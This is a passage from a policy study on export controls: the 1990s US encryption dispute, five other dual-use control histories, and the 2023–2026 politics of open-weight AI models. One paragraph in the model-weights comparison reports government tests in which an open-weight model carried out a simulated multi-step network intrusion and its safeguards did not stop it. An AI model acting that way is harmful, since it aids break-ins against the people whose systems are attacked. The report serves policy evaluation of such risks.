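Many members of Congress wanted to go further. Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill would have protected the right to use and sell any encryption, banned compulsory escrow and removed most export limits. Goodlatte first introduced it in 1996 and reintroduced it in February 1997. Technology companies backed it. In a press release, CCIA (1997), a trade association for computer and communications companies, called existing policy "bad for business, bad for the Internet, and bad for privacy rights".

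Five House committees considered the bill in 1997 and reached very different decisions.

| Committee | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | 14 May | Approved the bill |
| International Relations | 22 July | Approved it unanimously, with minor changes |
| National Security | 9 September | Voted 45–1 to replace the export section with continued controls |
| Intelligence | September | Approved a ban on selling encryption that police could not read |
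| Commerce | 24 September | Rejected a similar ban 35–16, then approved an amended bill 44–6 |

The House National Security Committee, which oversees the armed forces, wanted the president to set the maximum strength of encryption that could be exported without a licence. The defence secretary would have to agree to the export of anything stronger. Its report, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997), quotes the NSA's deputy director, who said that Goodlatte's bill would do "irreparable harm to national security". The committee also found a loophole in the bill that could have let a company force the government to allow the export of a supercomputer by loading commercially available encryption software onto it.

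The House Intelligence Committee's version of the bill, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997), was the most restrictive. Under it, anyone who sold encryption after 31 January 2000 without a way to give authorised people immediate access to the readable text could have faced five years in prison. *House Committee Approves Unprecedented Domestic Crypto Restrictions* reported at the time that the committee approved this version by voice vote behind closed doors. The bill was originally meant to loosen controls on encryption, but this version would have been the first American ban on ordinary encryption products.

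An FBI-backed amendment from Representatives Oxley and Manton would have added similar controls to the Commerce Committee's version. Groups that often disagreed signed EPIC's *An Open Letter to Members of the House Commerce Committee* (1997) opposing the amendment. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel who had defended Clipper in *Wired* in 1994, helped them. By 1997 he was advising private clients on encryption exports, and one member used his *Letter to Commerce Committee on Oxley/Manton* (1997) in the debate.

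The committee rejected the amendment and kept the export relief, as Seiger (1997) reported in *Oxley/Manton defeated 35-16*. But it added a national centre to the bill to help police access encrypted messages. Goodlatte's bill already made it a crime to use encryption to further another crime, and the committee's version set the maximum prison term at 10 years for a first offence and 20 for a later one. The ACLU welcomed the vote but withdrew its support for the bill, according to a press release that the journalist McCullagh (1997) circulated.

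The industry took much the same position throughout, so its alignment cannot explain why one committee voted unanimously for export relief and another voted 45–1 to keep controls. The committees' responsibilities explain the difference better. Members who oversaw the armed forces were thinking about intercepting enemy messages, and those who oversaw commerce about lost sales. Committee votes are not final outcomes, but these two count against the strong form of the claim, that the same alignment produces the same decision.

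The House never voted on the bill, even after Goodlatte reintroduced it and 258 of the 435 representatives eventually sponsored it. The companies had helped to stop a new domestic ban, but the support of a House majority was not enough to win them a new law on exports. This fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that the side defending existing policy has an advantage.

### The end of the limits

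In 1998 companies and advocacy groups formed Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied for the bill. Its members were technology firms, other businesses that used encryption, and groups from the left and right. Kehl and colleagues credit the coalition with helping to build support in both parties, but they do not separate its effect from that of the other campaigns.

The coalition's allies had evidence about the cost of export controls and about foreign competition. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over the next five years. The wide range shows how much the estimate depended on assumptions about hypothetical sales. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University reported that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products,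 which were on average about as good as American ones.

The administration gave way in stages:

- In September 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan, and eased the rules on stronger encryption for uses such as banking and health records.
- In August 1999 a presidential advisory subcommittee recommended raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits.
- On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove nearly all limits on retail encryption, whatever the key length.
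- In January 2000 the Commerce Department issued the new rules, which also freed published source code. Limits remained on sales to countries under sanctions and to foreign governments and armed forces.

### Rival explanations

Foreign competition made the controls harder to defend, but it does not fully explain the timing. Companies had been pointing to foreign products for years, and in November 1996 President Clinton told Congress that exports could harm national security even where similar foreign products existed. Officials wanted to slow the spread of encryption into ordinary software because the NSA still learned a great deal from unencrypted messages. A specialist product from a small foreign company threatened that aim less than stronger encryption in Microsoft's software would have.

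A court case may also have prompted the change in policy. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued when the government required a licence. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech. The White House announced its new policy four months later. On 30 September the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's ruling, but the government issued the new rules before the rehearing took place.

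The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and a judge dismissed his challenge in 1996. The lawsuits seem to have only partly shaped the January 2000 rules. Bernstein's case can help explain why the government freed published source code, but it did not concern the finished retail products that software companies most wanted to export.

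Electronic commerce gave the administration its own reason to change its policy. Online shops needed encryption to protect card payments, and by 1999 they commonly used 128-bit keys. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, points out that the Clinton administration wanted American companies to dominate this new market. Under Lindblom's theory, a government that depends on private investment might have loosened the limits even if no company had lobbied.

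Civil-liberties groups helped to defeat Clipper, but the ACLU and EPIC could not stop CALEA after Congress met the main concerns of the phone companies and EFF. Civil-liberties groups seem to have done best when industry wanted the same thing. Whittaker, who runs the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues that the victory mostly served business. Companies quickly used encryption to protect payments, but large e-mail providers did not make private messaging a standard feature. During the Clipper dispute, the writer Julian Dibbell warned that corporate America would become "an increasingly unreliable friend" (reprinted in the newsletter Keyed In).

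Some officials may simply have changed their minds. Gore championed Clipper, then announced the partial retreats of 1996 and 1998. But by September 1999 he was running for president and had a reason to please technology companies. The *New York Times* reported that the White House acted despite pressure from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies, so those agencies probably had not changed their minds.

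Whittaker suggests that the agencies could accept the change because they expected to get data from companies in other ways. In 2000 the NSA set up Bullrun, a programme to work around encryption, partly through relationships with technology firms. Whittaker admits to having no hard proof that officials planned this in advance, and the newspaper's account of their resistance makes such a plan less likely.

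Industry pressure was probably the main reason the issue stayed on the political agenda between 1996 and 1999, because companies had the money and the sales figures to keep returning to Congress. But the 40-bit limit survived years of strong industry opposition, and the White House, which made the final decision, also wanted online trade to grow and faced a court defeat. Most of the public agreed with the companies in the Clipper dispute, so that episode cannot show whether the government was responding to the companies or to the public.

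### How far the comparison with model weights holds

The strongest similarity between encryption software and open-weight models is that a government cannot recall either once people have copied it. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, a 2026 essay from a group that defends cryptocurrency, argues that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen a phone that the US government could tap. By the same reasoning, limits on American open-weight models would bind honest users while others ran Chinese models. In 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after closed commercial models had refused to process the attack data.

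Zimmermann wrote PGP without a data centre, and by 1999 hundreds of foreign companies sold encryption. Training a leading AI model, however, requires thousands of scarce chips. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

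A government that cannot control copies of a model might still control who makes the next one, through its power over chips and developers. This would matter more for AI than it did for encryption, because a good encryption method can stay useful for decades, while an open-weight model falls behind within months. Distillation weakens this kind of control. China also has its own chips and developers, so American limits alone would leave a large source of new models.

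The possible harms also differ, because encryption can hide a crime but cannot carry one out. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten with their safeguards switched off. These results give officials a more direct argument for controls than the FBI had in 1997, although the simulated network had weak defences.

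Perhaps the most important difference for political feasibility is that large AI companies have interests on both sides of the dispute over open-weight models. Few large firms stood to gain from the encryption limits, and AT&T's Clipper phone was a small part of its business. In 2026, closed developers could gain customers from a rule against open-weight models. Coin Center reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, warned that open models would lead to "full AI communism". Supporters of open weights therefore cannot count on a broad industry alliance like the one that opposed Clipper.

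The bargain behind CALEA would also be harder to repeat. Congress could pay cloud companies to build safety checks, just as it offered to pay telephone carriers, and could let them write the technical standards. That would not satisfy a developer such as Mistral, which earns part of its income from customers who run models on their own machines. Exempting such developers would protect their business but leave out the copies of models officials most wanted to control.

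## Case histories: five other dual-use controls

Companies eventually got most of what they wanted on encryption, so that case cannot show what happens when they lose permanently or ask for more regulation. Five other disputes over dual-use technology provide some evidence on these questions. Makers of computers, satellites and security software fought controls on their products, drug makers objected to a plan for international inspections, and chemical makers campaigned for one.

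### High-performance computers

Weapons designers use fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions and to design aircraft and submarines. The US government therefore required a licence to export any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

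Ordinary office workstations soon passed that speed, and their makers complained of losing foreign sales. Johnston (1998) recounts in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the industry lobbied through the 1992 election campaign and Bill Clinton's first year as president. In October 1993 the administration raised its definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS, arguing that its reforms let American firms compete freely in a $35 billion market. Companies then asked for further loosening. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, put the losses from the remaining controls at $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs.

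In October 1995 Clinton sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell freely to close allies but not at all to countries such as Iran and Iraq. Most of the later argument was about Tier 3, which included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. The table gives the speeds above which a sale to a Tier 3 buyer needed a licence.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
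|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The computer makers were united, with Apple, Dell, Intel and IBM all belonging to the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. According to the interviewer's notes in *Advocate Summary* (2000), the coalition's coordinator, Dan Hoydysh of Unisys, said most information-technology companies earned about half their revenue abroad. Few voters took any interest. In another *Advocate Summary*, a lobbyist on the same side said the issue "hasn't really engaged outside of the beltway", meaning outside political Washington.

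Attention to supercomputer exports rose in February 1997, when Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the ministry had bought American supercomputers without an export licence for use in a nuclear weapons laboratory. Under the 1995 rules, exporters judged for themselves whether a customer was civilian. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science, although the laboratory's own website described its work on nuclear explosives. In April a Commerce Department official testified that China had 47 American supercomputers.

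Representatives Floyd Spence and Ron Dellums proposed an amendment to tighten the rules. In *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997), the president of CCIA, a trade association, called it futile to control technology that officials had found two years earlier to be widely available. Congress tightened the controls anyway in November 1997, as part of the annual defence act. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check on the machines after delivery.

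The companies lost that fight but won back most of what they had lost within four years. The act let the president raise the 2,000 threshold after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. Clinton raised it to 6,500 and then to 12,500, and from March 2001 exporters no longer had to send the notices, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. The checks also fell behind. *Export Controls*, a review by Congress's General Accounting Office, counted 104 completed checks in fiscal 1998 and 286 machines still waiting for one, nearly two-thirds of them in China. Yet in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's requirements, even though the president had already removed much of the law's substance.

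Technical progress would have forced some increase in the thresholds whatever the companies did. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 2,000 would have covered almost every new office PC. But the civilian limit for Tier 3 grew 27-fold between early 1996 and early 2002, while the usual rule of thumb for chips, a doubling every 18 months, would have produced about a 17-fold increase.

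Companies also supplied some of the evidence that the controls no longer worked. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 loosening relied on a Stanford University study that gave too little evidence that fast computers were uncontrollable. Johnson (2000) testified for GAO in *Export Controls* that officials had based later thresholds on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-market chips, not on actual sales. Most of the supposed foreign supply came from American companies. Lobbying therefore probably affected the pace of the loosening more than its direction.

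### Commercial satellites

Satellites carry television and phone calls, but the rockets that launch them are similar to ballistic missiles. A manufacturer that uses a foreign rocket has to share some technical information with the launch company. American satellite makers such as Hughes and Loral used Chinese rockets and preferred to get export licences from the Commerce Department, which promotes trade, rather than the State Department, which licenses arms exports.

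President Clinton gave them what they wanted in March 1996, chiefly for commercial reasons, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. The administration also hoped that the prospect of space business would persuade China to tighten its controls on missile exports. The move drew little public attention at first.

By then two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed, in January 1995 and February 1996. Insurers wanted an explanation, so the manufacturers worked with the Chinese to analyse the failures. The Space Review reports that the Commerce Department reviewed the analysis, decided that an existing licence covered it and let it go to China. In April 1998 the *New York Times* published reports that prompted Congress to ask whether the companies had helped China to improve its missiles. Loral's chairman, Bernard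 Schwartz, was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, which did not help the industry.

The House set up a special committee under Representative Christopher Cox, and Congress used the next defence act to return control of satellite exports to the State Department. Clinton signed it on 17 October 1998, and the change took effect the following March. In *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999*, Congress declared that business interests "must not be placed above" national security. Most satellite companies said the change had hurt them, but the stricter system lasted almost 14 years. A January 2013 law again let the president take satellites off the munitions list, and rules issued in 2014 returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department, though the ban on exporting satellites to China stayed.

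This is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the claim. The affected companies opposed the law, but Congress passed it and officials enforced it for more than a decade. A defender of the strong form could reply that the space industry was split, because American rocket companies competed with the Chinese launchers and had something to gain from the law. Partisan conflict is another possible explanation. A Republican Congress was investigating a Democratic president, and it might have passed the law even if satellite makers had been far richer.

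### Meijer's account of the coalitions

*Trading with the Enemy* (Meijer, 2016) is the fullest scholarly study of American export policy toward China, and computers and satellites are two of its main subjects. It covers the three decades after the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979. According to Meijer's short summary of the book, *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition* (2016), it draws on 199 interviews in the United States, China and France, as well as declassified documents and diplomatic cables released by WikiLeaks.

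*Actors, Coalitions, and the Making of Foreign Security Policy* (Meijer, 2015) describes two opposing coalitions rather than a simple contest between companies and the government. The "Control Hawks", mostly members of Congress with allies in think tanks and the Pentagon, wanted strict export limits. The "Run Faster" coalition, which Meijer says grew after the Cold War, argued that the United States keeps its military lead by innovating faster than its rivals, and that export limits harm this effort by weakening the companies that supply the armed forces. Businesses also opposed strict limits, mostly because they wanted the sales.

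On this account, companies won when officials had their own security reasons to agree with them. Meijer concludes that Cold War-style technological containment had become hopeless against China, and gives four reasons: weaker international agreements, the worldwide spread of commercial technology, China's growing abilities, and pressure within the United States to relax the rules. Only the last involves American companies directly, and the summary does not indicate how much each contributed.

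In the review essay *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, Alter (2025) objects that the Run Faster arguments were largely old, since critics of unilateral controls had made them in the 1960s. Alter sees Defense Secretary Robert Gates's public support for reform as the new element, which made it harder for hawks in Congress to resist. Gates's support also helps explain why satellites could go back to Commerce. Alter adds that Meijer's picture of a profit-minded trade camp reinforces the hawks' own account, even though some people who wanted more trade believed it was the better security strategy.

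Alter's point about timing is more damaging. Meijer did the research during an unusual period when the Commerce, State and Defense departments all favoured reform. But hawks remained, and in October 2022 the United States began imposing broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China, which officials would hardly have tried if they thought containment hopeless.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) explains the weakening of export controls without domestic lobbying. It studies CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of controlled goods grew, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. If this were the whole explanation, controls should have weakened most where allies sold competing products. Yet the United States loosened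 its controls on fast computers, whose main suppliers were American apart from a few Japanese firms. Japan protested in 1993 that the Americans had gone too far, which suggests pressure at home.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Because many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, the treaty requires governments to declare certain commercial plants and admit international inspectors. Chemical companies lobbied for the treaty even though it imposed costs on them.

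The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 193 companies with more than 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a document by supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Smaller specialist manufacturers and the drug makers' association, PhRMA, also asked the Senate to approve the treaty. A senator pointed out in the Congressional Record that the industry had helped develop both the treaty and the draft American law to carry it out. Companies that had helped with the drafting knew what an inspection would involve. They also had reason to fear the United States staying out, since the treaty restricts members' trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined.

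The campaign fits Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists fairly well, with arms-control groups supplying the moral case. Opponents suspected a commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* raised the possibility that manufacturers hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran, but it did not show that any company had such plans.

On 24 April 1997, five days before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans voted for it, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting, so it would have failed if eight of those Republicans had voted no. Industry support may have mattered to some of the 29. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical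 Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes the president of the manufacturers' association as saying that senators acted surprised to find the industry lobbying for the treaty.

The treaty also had unusually broad political support. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that Ronald Reagan's administration began the negotiations and George H. W. Bush's administration signed the treaty. The Senate's Republican leader, Trent Lott, agreed to hold the vote and then voted yes. Support from Lott and from presidents of both parties could have won over wavering senators without help from chemical companies. Public opinion is harder to judge. Supporters cited a February poll in which 75% of respondents preferred a candidate who backed the treaty, but the pollster had first read them the arguments on both sides, so the result does not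 show that voters were following the issue.

The Senate attached conditions to its approval, and in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) Clinton described the accompanying resolution as one of "unusual breadth and scope". One condition required the government to go to a magistrate judge if a plant refused a routine inspection. Putting the treaty into practice was slower still. The Commerce Department published draft rules for industry only in mid-1999, and the Acronym Institute expected the period from signature to the first industry declaration to last close to seven years. European governments protested that their countries were meanwhile undergoing close to 60% of the industry inspections. Industry's united support helped to win the vote but did not make the government carry out the treaty on time.

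### Inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no system of inspections. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. Dando and Whitby (2025) describe the traditional approach it drew on, which combines government declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. This approach was close to what the Chemical Weapons Convention already required.

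PhRMA had supported the chemical treaty, but its members had much more to fear from the biological protocol. A drug company's most valuable secrets may be a strain of microbe and the conditions in which it grows, and a visitor might learn both from a sample or a few photographs. The companies also remembered a badly handled visit in February 1994, when the State Department brought Russian officials to a Pfizer site in Indiana.

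The drug makers were sceptical of inspections but did not reject them outright. In 2000 PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured a strong protocol, issued a joint paper describing a compromise usually called managed access. A government could shield confidential parts of a plant from inspectors, as long as it made every reasonable effort to answer their questions another way. Later, the think tank CSIS recruited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections, which suggests that some in the industry objected more to the scheme's design than to inspections themselves.

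The chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth, issued a full draft of the protocol in March 2001. On 25 July the American envoy, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying that the United States would be "unable to support the current text, even with changes", as the Arms Control Association reported. He argued that the protocol would do little to catch or deter cheats, and that inspections would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Mahley denied that lobbying by the pharmaceutical industry had decided the matter, according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service.

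An envoy would probably have denied it in any case, and protecting business secrets was one of the official reasons. But other parts of the government had their own reasons to reject the protocol. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency were running secret research on defences against germ weapons and did not want foreign inspectors near it. Critics writing in the Arms Control Association's journal described an administration that generally disliked arms treaties. Mahley argued in 2010 that the chemical treaty had been a poor model for the protocol. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a small laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample and destroy it before an inspector arrives.

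Companies may also have helped defeat the protocol indirectly, even if nobody in the White House acted on their lobbying. They had won managed access, which weakened the proposed inspections, and officials then objected that the inspections were too weak to be useful. The government still chose how much weight to give those concerns, just as it had chosen to back inspections of chemical plants.

The public paid little attention until the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five Americans and made germ weapons a prominent issue. But the administration had already decided against the protocol, and at the members' conference that November it still refused to revive it and offered other measures instead.

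### Intrusion software

Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences. Police and spies use it, and so do security firms hired to break into a client's network and find its weak points. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is an agreement among 42 countries on which arms and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013 its members added to the control list tools for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, along with equipment for monitoring internet traffic.

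Each member writes its own rules to carry out these decisions. The United States normally does so within a few months, according to the law firm Steptoe in *Cybersecurity Community Beware*. This time the Commerce Department waited until May 2015 and published only a draft. It also invited public comments, though it did not have to.

The draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) in the Federal Register, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It covered private research into software flaws as well as commercial products for testing networks. Applicants might have had to hand over source code, and officials would normally have refused a licence for tools that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. A security company with engineers in several countries might have needed permission to send details of a new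 flaw to its own staff abroad.

Security firms, researchers, civil-society groups and members of Congress opposed the draft. The Federal Register logged 264 comments, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) mentions almost 300. Many commenters said that the definitions covered too much, that licences would burden legitimate business, and that the limits on sharing technical knowledge could cripple security research. Few people outside the field followed the argument. In July 2015, during the comment period, hackers published files showing that the Italian spyware company Hacking Team had sold its products to repressive governments. This gave the rule's supporters a scandal to point to, but the draft still failed.

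The US government went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 and negotiated new wording. The December 2017 text focused on tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. It exempted ordinary software updates and information shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The American rule followed in October 2021 and, after a delay, took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

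The final rule created an exception that lets companies export these tools to most countries without a licence. Many sales to governments of security concern still need one, and no one may use the exception if they know that the buyer will break into systems without permission. To estimate the burden, the bureau looked at 980 shipments made in 2020 under existing categories, worth $39.1 million in total, and found that only 120, worth $1.9 million, would have required a licence. The rule also exempts anything already published, so a hacking tool that anyone can download needs no licence. A similar exemption in a rule on model weights would cover every open-weight model.

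The companies' influence is hard to separate from the quality of their argument. The bureau had also consulted government agencies responsible for cybersecurity, and a rule that slowed the reporting of flaws would have made government networks less safe too. Officials might have rewritten the text for that reason even if only a few academics had sent well-argued letters. Still, the changes closely matched the requests in the comments, as the weak form of the claim predicts.

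### Alignment against outcome

The computer and satellite disputes each include both a loosening and a tightening, so the five histories yield seven decisions. The table uses the outcomes defined earlier, such as shelved and weakened. The entries for alignment and attention are judgements, and another reader might change one or two.

| Decision | Companies | Public attention | White House | Outcome |
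|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise computer thresholds, 1993–1996 | United for | Low | For | Adopted |
| Tighten computer exports, 1997 | United against | Raised by the Russian sale | Had just loosened the rules | Adopted, then weakened by 2001 |
| Move satellites to Commerce, 1996 | For | Low | For | Adopted, reversed in 1998 |
| Return satellites to State, 1998 | United against | High | Against | Adopted, relaxed from 2013 |
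| Approve the chemical treaty, 1997 | United for | Moderate | For | Adopted with conditions, late in practice |
| Add inspections to the biological treaty, 2001 | Mostly against | Low | Against | Shelved |
| Control intrusion software, 2013–2021 | Mostly against | Low outside the field | For, then persuaded to narrow it | Weakened |

Companies got the decision they wanted four times and part of what they wanted on intrusion software. They lost twice, on computers in 1997 and satellites in 1998, and both times Congress acted after reports that American technology had helped Russian or Chinese weapons programmes. This fits Culpepper's view that business does best when few people are watching. The companies kept asking after each scandal had faded, and regained most of what they had lost in less than four years on computers and about 15 years on satellites.

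The White House's position explains the results almost as well. The president sided with the companies in all four wins, and in the two losses Congress overrode the companies and the administration together. No decision in the table involved united companies facing a president who refused to give way. The encryption dispute came closest, and the companies waited more than six years. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the administration's position could matter more than money, so some of these company wins may have been presidential decisions that the companies happened to like.

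The chemical and biological treaties look like the best matched pair, since both involved international inspections and PhRMA took a position on both. It backed the chemical treaty, which passed, and had doubts about the biological one, which failed. But the president had changed in between, the Senate decided on the chemical treaty while the executive branch decided on the biological one, and biological weapons are harder to find. Any of these differences could explain the outcomes even if PhRMA had no influence.

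Seven decisions are too few to separate such explanations. Even if alignment, attention and the president's position each had only two possible values, there would be eight combinations, and the table covers only a few. The decisions are not independent, because the 1998 satellite law was a reaction to the 1996 move. No industry in the table was evenly split, although a split is the most likely alignment on open-weight models. All seven decisions are also American.

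A more basic problem is that people write histories of controls because something notable happened to them. Johnson testified that the Commerce Department reviewed about 100,000 export licence applications a year around 1990 and about 12,000 a year by 2000. The list of controlled goods had shrunk a great deal, and historians have written about very few of those changes. Companies probably won some of them without attracting attention. In other cases a manufacturer may have asked for relief, been refused and given up. Choosing cases by their results can therefore make companies look either stronger or weaker than they are, and it is impossible to tell which from the chosen cases alone.

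Intrusion software shows how large the distortion could be. If the United States normally adopts Wassenaar's additions within months, most of them probably met little resistance, and a study of the one famous exception would be a poor guide to the rest. A better study would take every item Wassenaar added over ten years and record what the affected companies wanted before each government acted, then what happened to the item. The list of additions is public and the outcomes are in the Federal Register, so the hard part would be finding out what companies wanted when they submitted no comments.

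## The record on open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

The industry is more evenly split over open-weight models than it was in any of the older disputes, because a rule against them would hurt chip makers, hosts and open developers but could help companies that sell closed models. Lawmakers and officials have proposed such rules since 2023, but few have taken effect in the United States. Sharma (2026) observes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every one Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing.

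### Three early attempts

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. Its text exempted most open-source software but required developers of large "foundation models" to follow the new rules even if they published the weights.

Mistral, a French developer founded in spring 2023, wanted the EU's AI Act to regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. One of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper asking for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models.

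The final Act kept binding duties but made an exception for open models. Their developers need not write the technical documentation that closed developers must provide to regulators and to companies that build on the closed models. They must still publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The exception does not cover models that carry systemic risk.

The Act was weaker than Parliament's text on small open models but still covered the largest. Mistral got part of what it wanted, which fits the weak form of the claim. But the three governments had their own reason to help, since they wanted European competitors to the American labs. Parliament had also favoured open-source software before Mistral had a product. In February 2024, after the text was settled, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a closed flagship model. Some members of Parliament complained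 that a campaign for European independence had helped an American company.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration received more than 300 comments and reported in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, the danger that downloadable weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models and search engines. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep testing models and watching for warning signs so that it could act later. Meta and Hugging Face had argued against restrictions, and OpenAI had defended both open and closed release. Few companies wanted a rule and the evidence for one was thin, so we can't tell from this case whether industry preferences or weak evidence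 mattered more.

California came closer to a binding rule. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered open and closed models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters and be able to shut a model down. Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, and later amended the bill to make any company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result.

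The industry did not divide neatly into open and closed developers over California's SB 1047. Meta and Hugging Face opposed the bill, as did Google and OpenAI. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and wrote in August 2024 that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had published the weights of one of its models, supported the bill. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

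Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. His veto gave most of the large companies the outcome they wanted, but only after both chambers had passed the bill. Several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed it, which gave Newsom political cover that the companies alone could not have.

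### Four plans that officials dropped in 2025

The next attempts were aimed at Chinese models, and officials made them in private. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which appeared on 20 July 2026, describes four plans from the previous year:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory on the threat from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
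- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- In the summer, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four, according to Axios. One person close to the administration said that leading AI labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. If that is true, some of the best-connected AI companies repeatedly failed to get a rule they wanted. People close to an administration have their own interests, though, and Axios does not name the labs.

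The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* gives a different explanation, citing Reuters. A committee of several departments had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration then held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The two accounts may describe separate lists, or two reasons for the same decision. A belief in open models might explain why officials spared DeepSeek, but it can't explain why they spared CXMT, which makes memory chips. For the long list, at least, diplomacy is the better explanation.

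### Nine days in July

Moonshot AI revived the argument over open-weight models on 16 July 2026, when it announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. In blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

- **17 July:** David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, called the result "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks blamed American restrictions, including a push for federal agencies to approve models before release.
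- **19 July:** Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios revealed the four abandoned plans the next day and said that momentum for a ban was building again.
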